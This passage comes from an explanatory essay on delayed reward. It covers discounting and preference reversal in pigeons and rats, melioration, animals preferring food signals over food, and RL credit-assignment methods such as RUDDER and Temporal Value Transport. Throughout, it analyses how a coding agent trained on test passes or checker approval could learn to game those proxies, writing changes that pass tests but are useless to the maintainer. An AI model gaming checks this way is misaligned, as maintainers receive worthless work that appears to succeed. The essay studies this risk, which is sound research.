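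These figures assume that each feature of the reward acts independently, as Baum and Howard Rachlin proposed in 1969. Later experiments have produced conflicting results. Elliffe, Davison and Landon (2008), in *Relative reinforcer rates and magnitudes do not control concurrent choice independently*, tested five pigeons with many combinations of rate and amount. Sensitivity to each changed significantly with the ratio of the other, which should not happen if the two simply add. But when the researchers compared models, penalizing those with more adjustable parameters, the results were inconclusive. A model that let sensitivity to amount vary freely did worse for every pigeon than one with a single fixed value, and a simpler alternative did better for only two of the five. Elliffe and colleagues still rejected independence on balance. Simple addition is probably wrong in detail, though it may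 be adequate for rough predictions about rate and amount.

The evidence against the generalized law is clearer for delay and amount. Green and Snyderman (1980), in *Choice Between Rewards Differing in Amount and Delay*, let pigeons peck for entry to one of two waiting periods. The shorter ended with two seconds of access to grain and the longer with six. Within each condition, both delays grew but their ratio stayed the same, so the law predicts no change in preference. When the longer delay was three or six times the shorter, the birds chose the large reward less as the delays grew. When it was only one and a half times the shorter, they chose the large reward more. Choice therefore depends on the actual length of the delays as well as their ratio.

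### Why preferences reverse

The immediacy rule also fails when food comes at once. One divided by zero is infinite, so a pigeon offered a crumb now should ignore any amount of grain later. Most animal researchers now use a *hyperbolic* rule, which adds 1 to the denominator:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of a reward, and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Psychologists call this fall *discounting*. If k is 0.2 per second, a reward loses half its value in the first five seconds but takes another ten seconds to lose half of what remains.

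This uneven decline can make an animal change its mind without learning anything new. For example, an animal might choose between 2 units of food and 4 units ten seconds later.

| Delay to the 2 units | Delay to the 4 units | Value of the 2 units | Value of the 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 seconds | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.50 | 0.67 |

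An animal prefers the small reward when it is available immediately. If both rewards are delayed by another five seconds, the animal values them equally, and with any longer added delay it prefers the large one. The extra five seconds halve the value of the small reward but cut the value of the large one by only a quarter, because the original delay had already reduced that value. An animal that prefers the large reward when both are far off in time will therefore switch to the small one as they get closer.

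Exponential discounting, V = A × e^(−kD), cannot produce this reversal if both rewards have the same k. Moving both back by T seconds multiplies both values by e^(−kT), which leaves their ratio unchanged. With k at 0.1, the 2 units are worth 1.36 times as much as the 4 units, whether they are available now or in an hour. (The discount factor γ in reinforcement learning is exponential in this sense.)

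In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) tested six pigeons for preference reversal. A peck on a green key gave two seconds of grain after a delay, and a peck on a white key gave four seconds of grain after a delay four seconds longer. Every trial lasted a minute whatever the bird did, so taking the small reward halved the bird's food without bringing the next chance any sooner.

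With almost no delay before the small reward, all six pigeons preferred it. As Ainslie and Herrnstein lengthened both delays, every bird switched to the large reward on most or all trials before the shorter delay reached eight seconds. When the shorter delay returned to almost nothing, four birds went back to the small reward, but the other two kept choosing the large one every time. The experiment had by then lasted 11 months, and long experience of the large reward may have changed these two birds' choices. The formula does not account for that kind of change.

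The formula also gets the timing slightly wrong. For these rewards it predicts a switch at 4 − 1/k seconds, which is less than four for any k. Ainslie and Herrnstein give a range that extends to eight seconds, so at least one bird probably switched at more than four. The discrepancy disappears if four seconds at the feeder are worth less than twice as much to a pigeon as two seconds.

Rats also reversed their preferences in an experiment whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*. They chose between a small early reward and a large late one, with food in one phase and water in another. As the wait before both grew from 0 to 25 seconds, every rat switched to the large reward, except one in the water phase. People reverse less consistently. Ainslie reports no reversal when experimenters paid small sums of money over a single session, but regular reversals when the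 reward was relief from a loud noise, or money that was weeks or years away.

### Testing the shape of the curve

A preference reversal shows that one exponential rate cannot describe both rewards, but it doesn't prove that discounting is hyperbolic. Two exponential curves can also cross if the animal discounts large rewards more slowly than small ones. Mazur and Biondi (2009), in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, tested the shape of the discounting curve. They fixed the delay to one reward and adjusted the delay to the other many times a session, until the animal chose the two about equally often. They repeated this with other fixed delays and reward amounts.

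Suppose the smaller reward has the fixed delay D₁ and the larger has the adjustable delay D₂. If the two hyperbolic values are equal, then

D₂ = (A₂/A₁) D₁ + (A₂/A₁ − 1)/k

A plot of the adjustable delay against the fixed delay should be a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the larger amount to the smaller. With two pellets against one, each extra second before the single pellet should add two seconds to the delay before the pair. The exponential rule instead gives D₂ = D₁ + ln(A₂/A₁)/k, a line with a slope of 1 for any amounts.

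Mazur and Biondi compared one reward with two, one with three, and three with two. In both species the slopes depended on the ratio of the amounts, as the hyperbolic rule predicts. They were incompatible with a constant slope of 1, which rules out exponential discounting with a single rate. Exponential discounting could still produce other slopes if the rate changed with the size of the reward, but the rate would need a separate adjustment for each amount, whereas the hyperbolic rule predicts the slopes from the amounts alone.

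The height of the lines gives k, and the values of k suggested that rewards lose value four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons. Mazur (2000) had estimated the difference at three or four times in *Tradeoffs among delay, rate, and amount of reinforcement*. A delay that greatly reduces a reward's value for a pigeon may reduce it much less for a rat, so the specific delays in these studies don't apply to other kinds of learner.

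The hyperbola also describes how several rewards combine. In *Rats' choices between one and two delayed reinforcers*, each extra reward made an option more attractive, but later rewards added less. If k is 0.2, a pellet after five seconds is worth 0.5, and a second pellet after 15 seconds adds 0.25. Neither an exponential equation nor a reciprocal one, the type that includes the immediacy rule, predicted the rats' choices satisfactorily.

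Extra rewards between choices can also make animals more likely to choose the quick option. In *Effects of intertrial reinforcers on self-control choice*, Mazur gave pigeons the chance to earn extra food between trials, and their preference for the small early reward increased. This happened partly because choosing the small reward also made the extra food available sooner.

Researchers disagree about whether the hyperbola describes impatience. In most of these tasks, a pause after the food keeps every trial the same length. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (2019) describes an alternative in which animals underestimate this pause and so think that the small reward brings the next trial sooner. Such an animal would be trying to maximize food per second but misjudging how long each trial takes. If it counted the delay D before the food plus a constant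 c for everything else, it would rank rewards by A/(c + D). That gives the same ranking as A/(1 + kD) with k equal to 1/c, so choices alone cannot distinguish the two accounts. But animals become more willing to wait when experimenters signal the pause or mark its end with a small reward, so at least part of their apparent preference for quick rewards comes from underestimating the pause.

### Removing the quick option in advance

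If preference depends on how far off the rewards are in time, an animal might give up the quick reward in advance. Rachlin and Leonard Green (1972) tested this with pigeons in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*. When the birds chose between two seconds of grain now and four seconds of grain after a four-second delay, they took the small reward. In the main experiment, they first chose between two keys. After the same wait, one key led to the choice between the small and large rewards, and the other led only to the large delayed reward.

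When the wait was short, the pigeons picked the key that kept both options open, and then took the small reward. When it was long, they more often picked the key that left only the large reward, which psychologists call *commitment*. The birds could have done this without foreseeing their own impatience, because the large reward was worth more to them when both were far enough in the future.

*Commitment using punishment* (1996) describes a weaker kind of commitment. Pigeons could choose a path on which they could still take the small early reward but would be punished for it. They chose this path more often as the wait before the final choice grew longer. Once there, they sometimes took the small reward despite the punishment, so punishing the quick choice was less reliable than removing it.

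### Better at every step, worse overall

Delay can also mislead an animal when each choice changes the rewards for later choices. *Melioration* is the tendency to shift toward whichever option currently gives more reward for the time spent on it, without allowing for this effect. In Herrnstein's condition with 83% of the food on one key, that key gave 33 rewards an hour and the other about 7. If the bird divided its time in the same proportions, each key gave 40 rewards per hour spent on it, so the bird had no reason to shift further. Melioration therefore leads to matching, and the bird loses no food by matching on two variable-interval schedules.

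A meliorating bird loses food when a variable-interval key competes with a *variable-ratio* key, which delivers food after an unpredictable number of pecks. Food can become available on the interval key while the bird is away, but not on the ratio key. The bird would therefore get the most food by working mainly on the ratio key and visiting the interval key just often enough to collect what has become available. But these brief visits yield a lot of food for the time they take, so a meliorating bird makes them more and more often, until the interval key yields no more food per second spent there than the ratio key. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) reports that animals in such experiments typically lose between a quarter and a third of the available rewards.

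People do this too. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) had 30 students each make 800 choices between two buttons that paid either two cents or nothing. One button was always about 33 percentage points more likely to pay than the other. But the more often a student had pressed that button in the last ten choices, the less likely both buttons were to pay. On average, each press of it gained a third of a payment immediately but lost two thirds of a payment over the next ten choices. A student who always pressed it would win a third of the time and earn $5.33, while one who never pressed it would win two thirds of the time and earn $10.67.

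Neth and colleagues gave some of the students a second, more accurate source of information. Every ten choices, these students saw a forecast of how much they would earn if they carried on as before and how much they would earn with the best strategy. The forecast covered the next 20 choices for one group and the rest of the session for another.

| Ten students in each group | Average earnings | Presses of the better button | Students who mostly pressed the better button |
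|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | $7.27 | 38% | 1 |
| Forecast for 20 choices | $7.81 | 46% | 2 |
| Forecast for the rest of the session | $8.18 | 55% | 3 |

The averages rose with the length of the forecast, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only ten students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A firmer result is that, over the whole session, 20 of the 30 students significantly favored the tempting button, including five of the ten who saw the longest forecast. Students who found the better strategy seldom abandoned it. The forecasts showed students that they were losing money but not which button to press, and many of the wrong presses still earned an immediate payment.

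The students may have meliorated because they couldn't work out the rule, rather than because they couldn't resist a quick two cents. Whether they stayed with a button depended mainly on the last payment or two, but each press affected the next ten. Neth and colleagues built a simple learning program for the same task. It meliorated when it credited each payment only to the latest press, and it reliably found the better strategy only when it spread the credit over at least the last five. Sims, Neth and colleagues later argued in *Melioration as Rational Choice* (2013) that melioration can be the best strategy for someone who doesn't yet know how the task works. Herrnstein and colleagues found that people did worse when the effect of a choice was spread over more of the later choices. Telling people how to earn the most helped only partly, which suggests that ignorance of the rule was not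 the whole problem.

### All-or-nothing choice

Animals divide their behavior in proportion to reward mainly when food builds up on the option they are not using. If both keys deliver food on ratio schedules, a peck on the better key is always more likely to produce food, however long the bird has left the other key alone, so animals tend to peck the better key almost exclusively. The matching law still holds, but trivially, since one key gets all the pecks and supplies all the food. Melioration and maximization lead to the same choice in this case.

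The coding agent's rewards are closer to this case, because each depends only on the attempt. Its tests run on every submission, and approvals don't accumulate for the kinds of change it has stopped writing. Suppose it must choose between a change that passes the tests and one that the maintainer would like, and the first earns more reward. The generalized matching law would suggest that the agent will divide its effort unevenly between the two. But because it gains nothing by returning to the second now and then, it has a reason to abandon that option altogether.

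The pigeons' choices also differ from the agent's in what the quick reward is worth. The experiments varied the timing, frequency and amount of food, but a pigeon that took two seconds of grain at once still got what it wanted, though less than it could have had. The agent can pass a test with a change that is useless to the maintainer. Because the quick reward was always real food, these experiments cannot measure how much accuracy an animal would give up for speed.

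## When animals prefer a signal of food to more food

Animals will also work for conditioned reinforcers, which are signals that have become rewarding because food follows them, such as the tone in Williams's experiment. That tone helped the rats get their food, but pigeons will choose an option for its signals even when another option would give them more food.

Pigeons will work for signals that don't get them more food. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* (Macías, Machado and Vasconcelos, 2024) describes a 1952 experiment in which pecking a white key produced food at some times and not at others. Stepping on a pedal turned the key green when food was available and red when it was not. The pigeons learned to press the pedal even though it had no effect on the food. In later experiments, by contrast, birds got signals only if they accepted less food.

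### Giving up food for a color

*When good news leads to bad choices* (McDevitt, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) reviews these later experiments. One of the most extreme results came from Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall in 2010. Eight hungry pigeons chose between two white keys. A single peck brought up a color for 10 seconds, and then the bird either got food or did not.

| Option | Color | How often it appeared | Food after 10 seconds |
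|---|---|---|---|
| 20% option | Food color | 20% of choices | Always |
| 20% option | No-food color | 80% of choices | Never |
| 50% option | Third color | 20% of choices | Half the time |
| 50% option | Fourth color | 80% of choices | Half the time |

Each session had 20 choices, along with 40 trials on which only one key lit up, so the birds kept sampling both options. In the twelfth session they chose the 20% option 96.9% of the time. Choosing the 20% option 20 times would have earned them about four meals, 60% fewer than the roughly ten they would have earned from the 50% option.

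Pigeons often favor one side, so Stagner and Zentall swapped the two options. After 12 more sessions, the birds chose the 20% option on its new side 87.5% of the time. The experimenters then marked the options with a circle and a plus sign that could appear on either side. The birds still chose the 20% option 88.1% of the time, so a habit of pecking in one place can't explain the preference.

In the last phase, food followed each color of the 20% option 20% of the time. The option gave as much food as before, but its colors no longer showed whether food was coming. The birds' choice of this option fell to 12.2%, so they could tell which option gave more food and preferred that one when the colors were uninformative. Because both colors became uninformative at the same time, this phase does not show whether the birds had been attracted by the color that signaled food or by being able to tell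 the outcomes apart.

Zentall, in *What Suboptimal Choice Tells Us About the Control of Behavior*, reports no sign that pigeons correct the preference with extensive practice. Hunger strengthened the preference in a related experiment that McDevitt and colleagues describe, in which pigeons chose between a 50% chance of food with informative colors and a 75% chance without them. Pigeons kept at 75% of their normal weight chose the 50% option 84% of the time, compared with 32% for pigeons kept at 90%.

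### An immediate signal and delayed food

The length of the wait for food also affects the preference. In experiments that Marcia Spetch and colleagues published in 1990, pigeons chose between a key that always led to food and one that led to food half the time, with colors that signaled whether food was coming. They chose the less reliable key more often when food came after 30 seconds than after 5 or 10. Lengthening the wait from 30 to 50 seconds made no difference.

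Discounting may explain this. Under the hyperbolic rule with k at 0.2 per second, food keeps half its value after a five-second wait but only a seventh after 30 seconds. The color appears immediately in both cases. If it loses less value than the food does, a longer wait gives it more influence over the choice. In line with this, McDevitt and colleagues report that pigeons that discounted more steeply in a separate task also chose the poorer option more often.

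In a 1997 experiment, McDevitt, Spetch and Dunn delayed the signal without delaying the food by leaving the keys dark for the first five seconds of the wait. Without this gap, pigeons choosing between the same two kinds of key chose the poorer one 54% of the time. When the gap came before the food color on the poorer key, the birds shifted strongly to the richer one. A gap before the no-food color, or before the food color on the richer key, made little difference. So the food color on the poorer key had been reinforcing the choice of that key, and it had to appear promptly to do so.

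In *When good pigeons make bad decisions*, Pisklak, McDevitt and colleagues (2015) let pigeons choose between a better option, which gave food after either 10 or 40 seconds, and a worse option, which gave either food after 10 seconds or nothing after 40. The pigeons preferred the worse option when colors signaled the outcomes. Shortening only the 40-second wait for food sharply reduced this preference, but shortening only the 40-second wait that ended without food had little effect. The first change also made the better option more attractive in itself, because its food came sooner.

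### Why the food color is so attractive

Zentall and colleagues attribute the preference to *contrast* between what a bird expects and what it then sees. A bird that pecks the 20% option should expect food with a probability of 0.2. The food color raises this by 0.8, to 1, while the no-food color lowers it by only 0.2. On the 50% option, the probability stays at 0.5.

The bad news is smaller but comes four times as often, so the two effects cancel exactly:

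0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0

Contrast can therefore favor the 20% option only if a disappointment counts for less than a pleasant surprise of the same size.

A simpler explanation is that pigeons compare the best signal each option offers and largely ignore how often it appears. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (Smith, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) tested this with ten birds. One option led either to a color that was always followed by food or to ten seconds of darkness and no food. The other always led to a color that was followed by food half the time. The researchers made the fully reliable color rarer in two steps.

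| Perfect signal appears on | Choice of that option | Choice predicted by the Δ–Σ model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of choices | 89% | 98% |
| 25% of choices | 87% | 92% |
| 12.5% of choices | 80% | 73% |

The last column comes from a model that Macías and colleagues use, in which the value of an option is

V = Σ^c × e^(βΔ)

Here Σ is the option's overall probability of food, and Δ is the difference between the probabilities of food after its two signals. The constants c and β set how much each matters, and a bird chooses each option in proportion to its value. Stagner and Zentall's last two phases, with choice shares of 88.1% and 12.2%, give c ≈ 2.15 and β ≈ 3.98. With these constants, the model predicts a steeper decline than Smith and colleagues found, which supports their view that frequency matters little. The comparison is rough because the constants come from other birds.

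If only the best signal mattered, pigeons should be indifferent between an option that always gives food and one that gives food half the time and perfectly signals when it will come. Smith and colleagues found that their birds still chose the option with less food 66.5% of the time, which they attributed to the birds having long preferred it in training. But Zentall's review describes a later experiment in which pigeons were indifferent at first and came to prefer the option with less food as training continued. Zentall now thinks that contrast adds to the value of the signal.

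McDevitt and colleagues propose the *signals for good news* account, in which a color reinforces a choice only if it improves on what the peck already led the bird to expect. A peck on the always-food key guarantees food, so the color that follows does not improve on what the bird expects. This explains why a gap before that color had little effect, even though the color was as accurate as the one on the poorer key. The delayed food also influences choice in this account, but less as the wait grows.

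The account predicts that birds should switch to the option with more food if they must peck for a long time before any color appears. After a long wait, even an uninformative color is rewarding, because it means that food may now be close. Both options then have rewarding signals, so the birds should choose based on the amount of food. *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* (McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the 20% and 50% options. Pigeons chose the 20% option 92% of the time when one peck was enough to produce a color, but 20% of the time when a color appeared after an average of 30 seconds of pecking. The researchers had predicted this reversal from the timing alone, without fitting the model to the birds' choices. Accounts based only on probabilities of food do not predict it.

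*Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025) points out a difficulty with using conditioned reinforcement to explain this preference. If an animal gives up a lot of food for a signal, the signal has to be more reinforcing than the food that gave it its value. This is more plausible when the signal is immediate and the food is delayed, but none of these experiments measured the value of the signal and the value of the food separately.

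### The dispute over bad news

These accounts mostly treat the no-food color as unimportant, and several results support this. McDevitt and colleagues report that lengthening the no-food period from 5 to 55 seconds had no effect on choice. Other experimenters found that pigeons still preferred the option with the no-food color when that color appeared on 95% of choices.

An experiment by Jennifer Laude and colleagues suggested that birds respond less to a signal for no food as they learn. The researchers measured *inhibition*, which is how much the no-food signal suppresses pecking at a signal for food when both appear together. The no-food signal was inhibitory early in training but became less so as the birds' preference for the option that produced it grew.

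González and Blaisdell, in *The Role of Inhibition in the Suboptimal Choice Task* (2021), found the opposite. They objected that Laude and colleagues had used a vertical line for no food and colors for everything else, and pigeons notice colors more easily. In their experiments, five pigeons pecked less at a food signal when the no-food signal appeared beside it than when an unfamiliar one did. As training went on, the birds pecked less at the no-food signal and more often chose the option that included it. Both changes could result from practice, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. Across birds at the end of training, the correlation between the two was −0.42 and not significant (p = 0.27), as expected with only five birds.

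In *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* (2023), González and Blaisdell tested whether changing how often food followed the signals would change pigeons' choices. Eight pigeons first learned to prefer an option that gave food 20% of the time over one that gave it 50% of the time. The researchers then began giving food half the time after the signal that had meant no food. This raised the 20% option's rate to 60%, but the birds chose it less than before. In a separate test, the researchers stopped giving food after the more common signal on the 50% option. This cut its rate to 10%, and the birds chose it more.

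González and Blaisdell conclude that an inhibitory signal can attract a bird to the option that produces it. They acknowledge that contrast could also explain the results, because each change halved the difference in Δ between the options. The experiment makes it hard to deny that the no-food signal has some influence, but it doesn't show that inhibition is the reason.

Zentall suggests that ignoring a signal that no food is coming does little harm in nature, where an animal can look elsewhere. If a pigeon could leave as soon as the no-food color appeared and choose again at once, it would get a meal for every 10 seconds of waiting on the 20% option, compared with every 20 seconds on the 50% option. In the laboratory it has to wait out the no-food color, so preferring the 20% option gets it less food than the 50% option would.

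The preference also varies between species. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) reports that pigeons and starlings choose informative signals even when these come with 80% less food, while rats have accepted at least 20% less. But rats preferred the option with more food in a task that imitates foraging (González-Barriga and Orduña, 2024, *Rats’ performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*).

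### How far the comparison with proxy rewards goes

Unlike the coding agent's tests, the food color was never wrong. The pigeons erred by valuing it out of proportion to the food that the option delivered. Their behavior is evidence that a learned stand-in for reward can outweigh the reward itself in a choice, especially when the stand-in is immediate and the reward is late. It is not evidence that a learner will follow a stand-in that often fails to predict the reward.

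A signal that is always right can still be a poor guide if it misses many good outcomes. Suppose an automatic checker approves a change only when it is certain that the change is good, and it is never wrong. An agent can write simple changes, of which 20% are good and the checker recognizes all the good ones. Or it can write complex changes, of which 50% are good but the checker recognizes none. If the trainer gives 1 for each good change when the maintainer's verdict arrives and an extra *w* for the checker's approval, the average rewards are

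simple changes: 0.2 × (1 + w)
complex changes: 0.5

The agent earns more from simple changes whenever *w* is above 1.5, although it produces fewer good ones.

In this example the trainer sets the value of the signal, whereas the pigeons learned it. A program that averaged the food from each option would value the first at 0.2 and the second at 0.5, and choose the second. To make the pigeons' mistake, it would need something like their bias toward good news, or an extra reward for the signal.

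The pigeons also stopped favoring the 20% option once its colors no longer signaled whether food was coming. By contrast, if a trainer counts a passed test as 1, the agent still receives 1 for passing even when passing no longer has any connection with the maintainer's approval. The score from a learned reward model, a program that predicts human judgments, also keeps its value unless the trainer updates the model with new judgments.

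## How learning algorithms carry a late reward back to an earlier action

Researchers have to measure how much a delay weakens a reward for an animal, but they can often calculate it for a learning program because a programmer chose the formula that links rewards to earlier actions. The relevant delay is the within-episode delay, counted in steps, and many formulas shrink a reward a little for each step. Even when a formula doesn't shrink the reward, it is still unclear which of many earlier actions earned it.

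### The discount factor

The discount factor γ shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay, unlike the hyperbolic curve that describes discounting in animals. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of its full size. In general, a reward falls to about 37% of its full size after 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the agent's *effective horizon*. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung et al., 2019) notes that an agent can adapt its behavior only to consequences within roughly a multiple of this horizon.

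Suppose that a proxy pays 0.01 on each of 500 steps and that an accurate reward of 1 arrives at step 500. At the first step, their discounted values are

proxy: 0.01 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁴⁹⁹)
accurate reward: 1 × γ⁴⁹⁹

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Proxy | Accurate reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.99 | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 3.94 | 0.61 | 6.5 |
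| 1 (no discounting) | unlimited | 5 | 1 | 5 |

With γ at 0.99, the proxy rewards together are worth 150 times as much as the accurate reward. Without discounting, they are worth five times as much, because 500 rewards of 0.01 add up to 5 and the accurate reward is 1. Discounting therefore explains a factor of 30, and the number and size of the rewards explain the remaining factor of 5.

These totals can exaggerate the proxy's influence, because a reward's influence depends on how much it changes with the agent's behavior. If the proxy gives a reward of 0.01 on every step whatever the agent does, it adds the same amount to the return of every action. It then raises no action's advantage, so it doesn't teach the agent to prefer any action over another. The exception is an agent that can prolong the attempt, since a reward on every step encourages it to do so.

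For example, suppose a shortcut at the first step earns the proxy reward on each of the next 50 steps, when careful work would earn none, and doesn't affect the proxy after that. The shortcut also cuts the chance of the accurate reward from 90% to 20%. Without discounting, the shortcut gains 0.50 in proxy reward and loses 0.70 in expected accurate reward, so careful work is better. With γ at 0.99, discounting reduces the gain to 0.39 and the loss to less than 0.005, so the agent should learn to take the shortcut.

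Programmers accept this risk because discounting also reduces noise. A reward hundreds of steps away depends on many chance events unrelated to the current action, so giving it less weight makes the updates steadier.

### Observed returns and predicted returns

The most direct way to judge an action is to wait until the episode ends and use the return that followed the action, called the *Monte Carlo return*. This return is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average, but it has high *variance* because it also reflects everything else that happened after the action.

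Suppose the coding agent has a 55% chance of passing the tests if it starts a repair one way and a 50% chance if it starts another way. Each attempt yields only a 1 or a 0, so the trainer would need about 800 attempts with each start to make the five-point difference twice its standard error.

*Temporal-difference learning* replaces the rest of the episode with a prediction. The program keeps a *value function* V(s), its estimate of the return from situation s. After each step it calculates an error:

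δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next situation. The program then changes V(s) by a fraction α of this error, where α is the *learning rate*.

An accurate value function removes the delay because the error shows immediately whether an action helped. Suppose that before step 12 the coding agent has a 0.5 chance of passing the tests, and that picking the wrong function to repair at that step lowers the chance to 0.1. With γ at 1, the error at step 12 is −0.4, although the tests are still 188 steps away.

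But the predictions are wrong when training starts, and each one learns mainly from the next, which is also wrong, so the estimates are *biased*. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) analyzed how slowly a late reward corrects them. If every prediction starts at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the first episode changes only the last prediction, the second can also change the one before it, and so on. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first change to the prediction ten steps before the last one is 0.1¹¹ of the reward, or one hundred-billionth.

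Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay. The size of the first update isn't enough to establish this, because later updates add up. If every episode follows the same path and the learning rate stays at 0.1, the prediction ten steps before the reward passes half its correct value after roughly 110 episodes, and the prediction 100 steps before it does so after roughly 1,000, so learning time grows in proportion to the delay. Exponential growth requires a further condition, such as a learning rate of 1/i at the i-th update, for which earlier researchers had proved it.

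Monte Carlo methods update each earlier estimate directly from the full return, so a late reward doesn't have to pass back one step at a time. However, uncertainty about that reward adds variance to the estimate for every earlier situation that can lead to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of affected situations can grow exponentially with the delay.

### Traces between the two methods

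Many programs combine the two methods with *eligibility traces*. A trace records how recently the program took a particular action in a particular situation. The program adds 1 to the trace when it takes the action and multiplies every trace by γλ at each step, where the trace parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. When an error δ occurs, the program updates all its estimates in proportion to their traces. An estimate from k steps earlier therefore changes by

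α × (γλ)ᵏ × δ

If λ is 0, only the latest estimate changes, as in simple temporal-difference learning. If λ is 1, the method amounts to using Monte Carlo returns. *Generalized advantage estimation* uses the same weights to calculate the advantage of an action at step t:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

When γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus V(sₜ). A lower λ gives less weight to distant errors, so the advantage estimate has less variance but depends more on the accuracy of nearby predictions.

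How much this weakens the effect of a late reward depends on those predictions. If the value function already predicts a lower reward after the wrong choice at step 12, the error of −0.4 appears there at full weight. The final test result then produces a smaller error, so it matters little that hardly any of that error reaches step 12. If the value function has learned nothing, the whole error appears at the end, and with γ at 1 and λ at 0.95, less than a ten-thousandth of it reaches step 12.

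### Paying the reward earlier

RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose, tries to remove the delay by moving the reward. A neural network studies finished episodes and learns to predict the final return at every step. The change in its prediction then becomes the reward for that step:

new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction before step t

When an episode can only succeed or fail, the reward for each action is the change in the chance of success. If picking the wrong function at step 12 lowered that chance by 0.4, it would bring a reward of −0.4 at once. The network learns from the actual return of each episode, so information about the outcome doesn't have to move back one step at a time, as it does in temporal-difference learning.

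A correction at the end of each episode makes the new rewards add up to the original return, so the best policy stays the same even if the network predicts badly. If the network predicts perfectly, the expected future reward after any step is zero, so the program only has to average the immediate rewards.

An earlier action can go uncredited because later situations often already show its result. In an example adapted from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, a network that is shown a repaired watch doesn't have to remember the repair, so the repair gets no credit. RUDDER reduces this problem by giving the network the differences between successive situations, so it has to add up the causes as they occur.

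Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a task that set a quick reward against a late one. Two particular opening moves lost the agent 50 points at the second step but earned 150 points at the twentieth. Any other opening earned 50 points at the second step and nothing later. The first option was better by 50 points overall, but with λ at 0.9 a trace passes only 15% of a surprise back over 18 steps, or about 22 of the 150 points. A learner that relies on traces will therefore favor the quick 50 points until its predictions improve. RUDDER learned the better opening significantly faster than the trace methods in 100 trials. The task did not use discounting. With γ at 0.97, the late reward would count for only 87 points, and taking the quick one would be the correct policy.

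RUDDER's results on 52 Atari video games were more modest. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added it to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The combination finished training with a higher average score than PPO alone in 29 games and a lower one in 23. RUDDER helped more in four games that the researchers selected for their late rewards. They acknowledge that its extra network takes time to train, has trouble with very long episodes and can introduce false rewards.

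### Apples before the late reward

Rewards that come before a late reward can obscure it, even if the late reward isn't discounted for its delay. Hung and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated this in simulated rooms. In one task, the agent first had to find a colored square in a small maze, which earned no reward. It then spent 30 seconds in another room collecting apples for points. Finally, it saw four colored squares and earned a reward if it went to the one that matched the first. In another task, the agent had to pick up a key at the start to open a door after collecting the apples.

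The apples were not a proxy for the final reward, and collecting them did not prevent the agent from earning it. Finding the square or the key did not affect the number of apples either. But the return for the agent's first actions included all the apple points, which varied from one episode to the next. Hung and colleagues expressed the effect as a signal-to-noise ratio for the policy update without discounting:

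signal-to-noise ratio ≈ ‖average update‖² / (variance of apple reward × C + variance without apples)

The factor C does not depend on the rewards. The average update points in the direction that would improve the agent's behavior, and the denominator measures how much individual updates vary around that average. If the apples add nine times as much variance as everything else, the ratio falls to a tenth, and the program must average ten times as many episodes to restore it.

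The results for the matching task fit this argument. When apples were worth nothing, agents with a discount factor close to 1 learned to look for the square. When a random number of apples gave one point each, an agent with a discount factor of 0.998 still learned, but more slowly. When each apple was worth five points and the total had a variance of 630, none of the ordinary agents learned to look for the square. The agents also failed when Hung and colleagues raised the variance of the apple reward without changing its average. In the key task, even a simple agent without an external memory succeeded if the apple reward varied little. The decisive factor was therefore how unpredictable the apple points were, since neither the 30-second delay nor the points alone were enough to prevent learning.

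Discounting could not solve the problem. The 30 seconds contained 450 steps. With γ at 0.96, the agent's horizon was 25 steps, so the noise from most of the apples never reached its first actions, but the final reward shrank to about a hundred-millionth of its size over the gap. With γ at 0.998, the final reward kept 41% of its size, but much of the noise from the apples also reached the first actions.

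Hung and colleagues' solution, Temporal Value Transport, passes value directly from a late moment to an earlier one. Their agent stores what it sees and retrieves these memories when it makes decisions and predictions. If the agent strongly retrieves a memory from the first room while in the last one, the algorithm adds most of the value the agent now predicts to the reward from when the agent formed the memory. For example, an agent that sometimes picks up the key by chance learns to recall this when it reaches the door, because having the key predicts success. The algorithm then adds the value of opening the door to the reward for picking up the key.

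With this method, the agent learned both tasks despite the apples. In the key task, the return it used for its early actions had nearly two orders of magnitude less variance than the full return. However, the method can also send value back to memories unrelated to the reward. On one task that did not require long-term credit, the agent did slightly worse with the method than without it. The method also did not help in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent must complete a long sequence of actions by chance before it sees any reward.

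The experiment is evidence that quick rewards can overpower a late one even when they don't draw the agent away from it. A proxy that varies for reasons outside the agent's control adds noise to every return that includes it, even if it doesn't favor any action. The results from the rats that learned with a 64-second delay after time in an empty box also support this, since what they had learned about the box mattered as well as the length of the delay.

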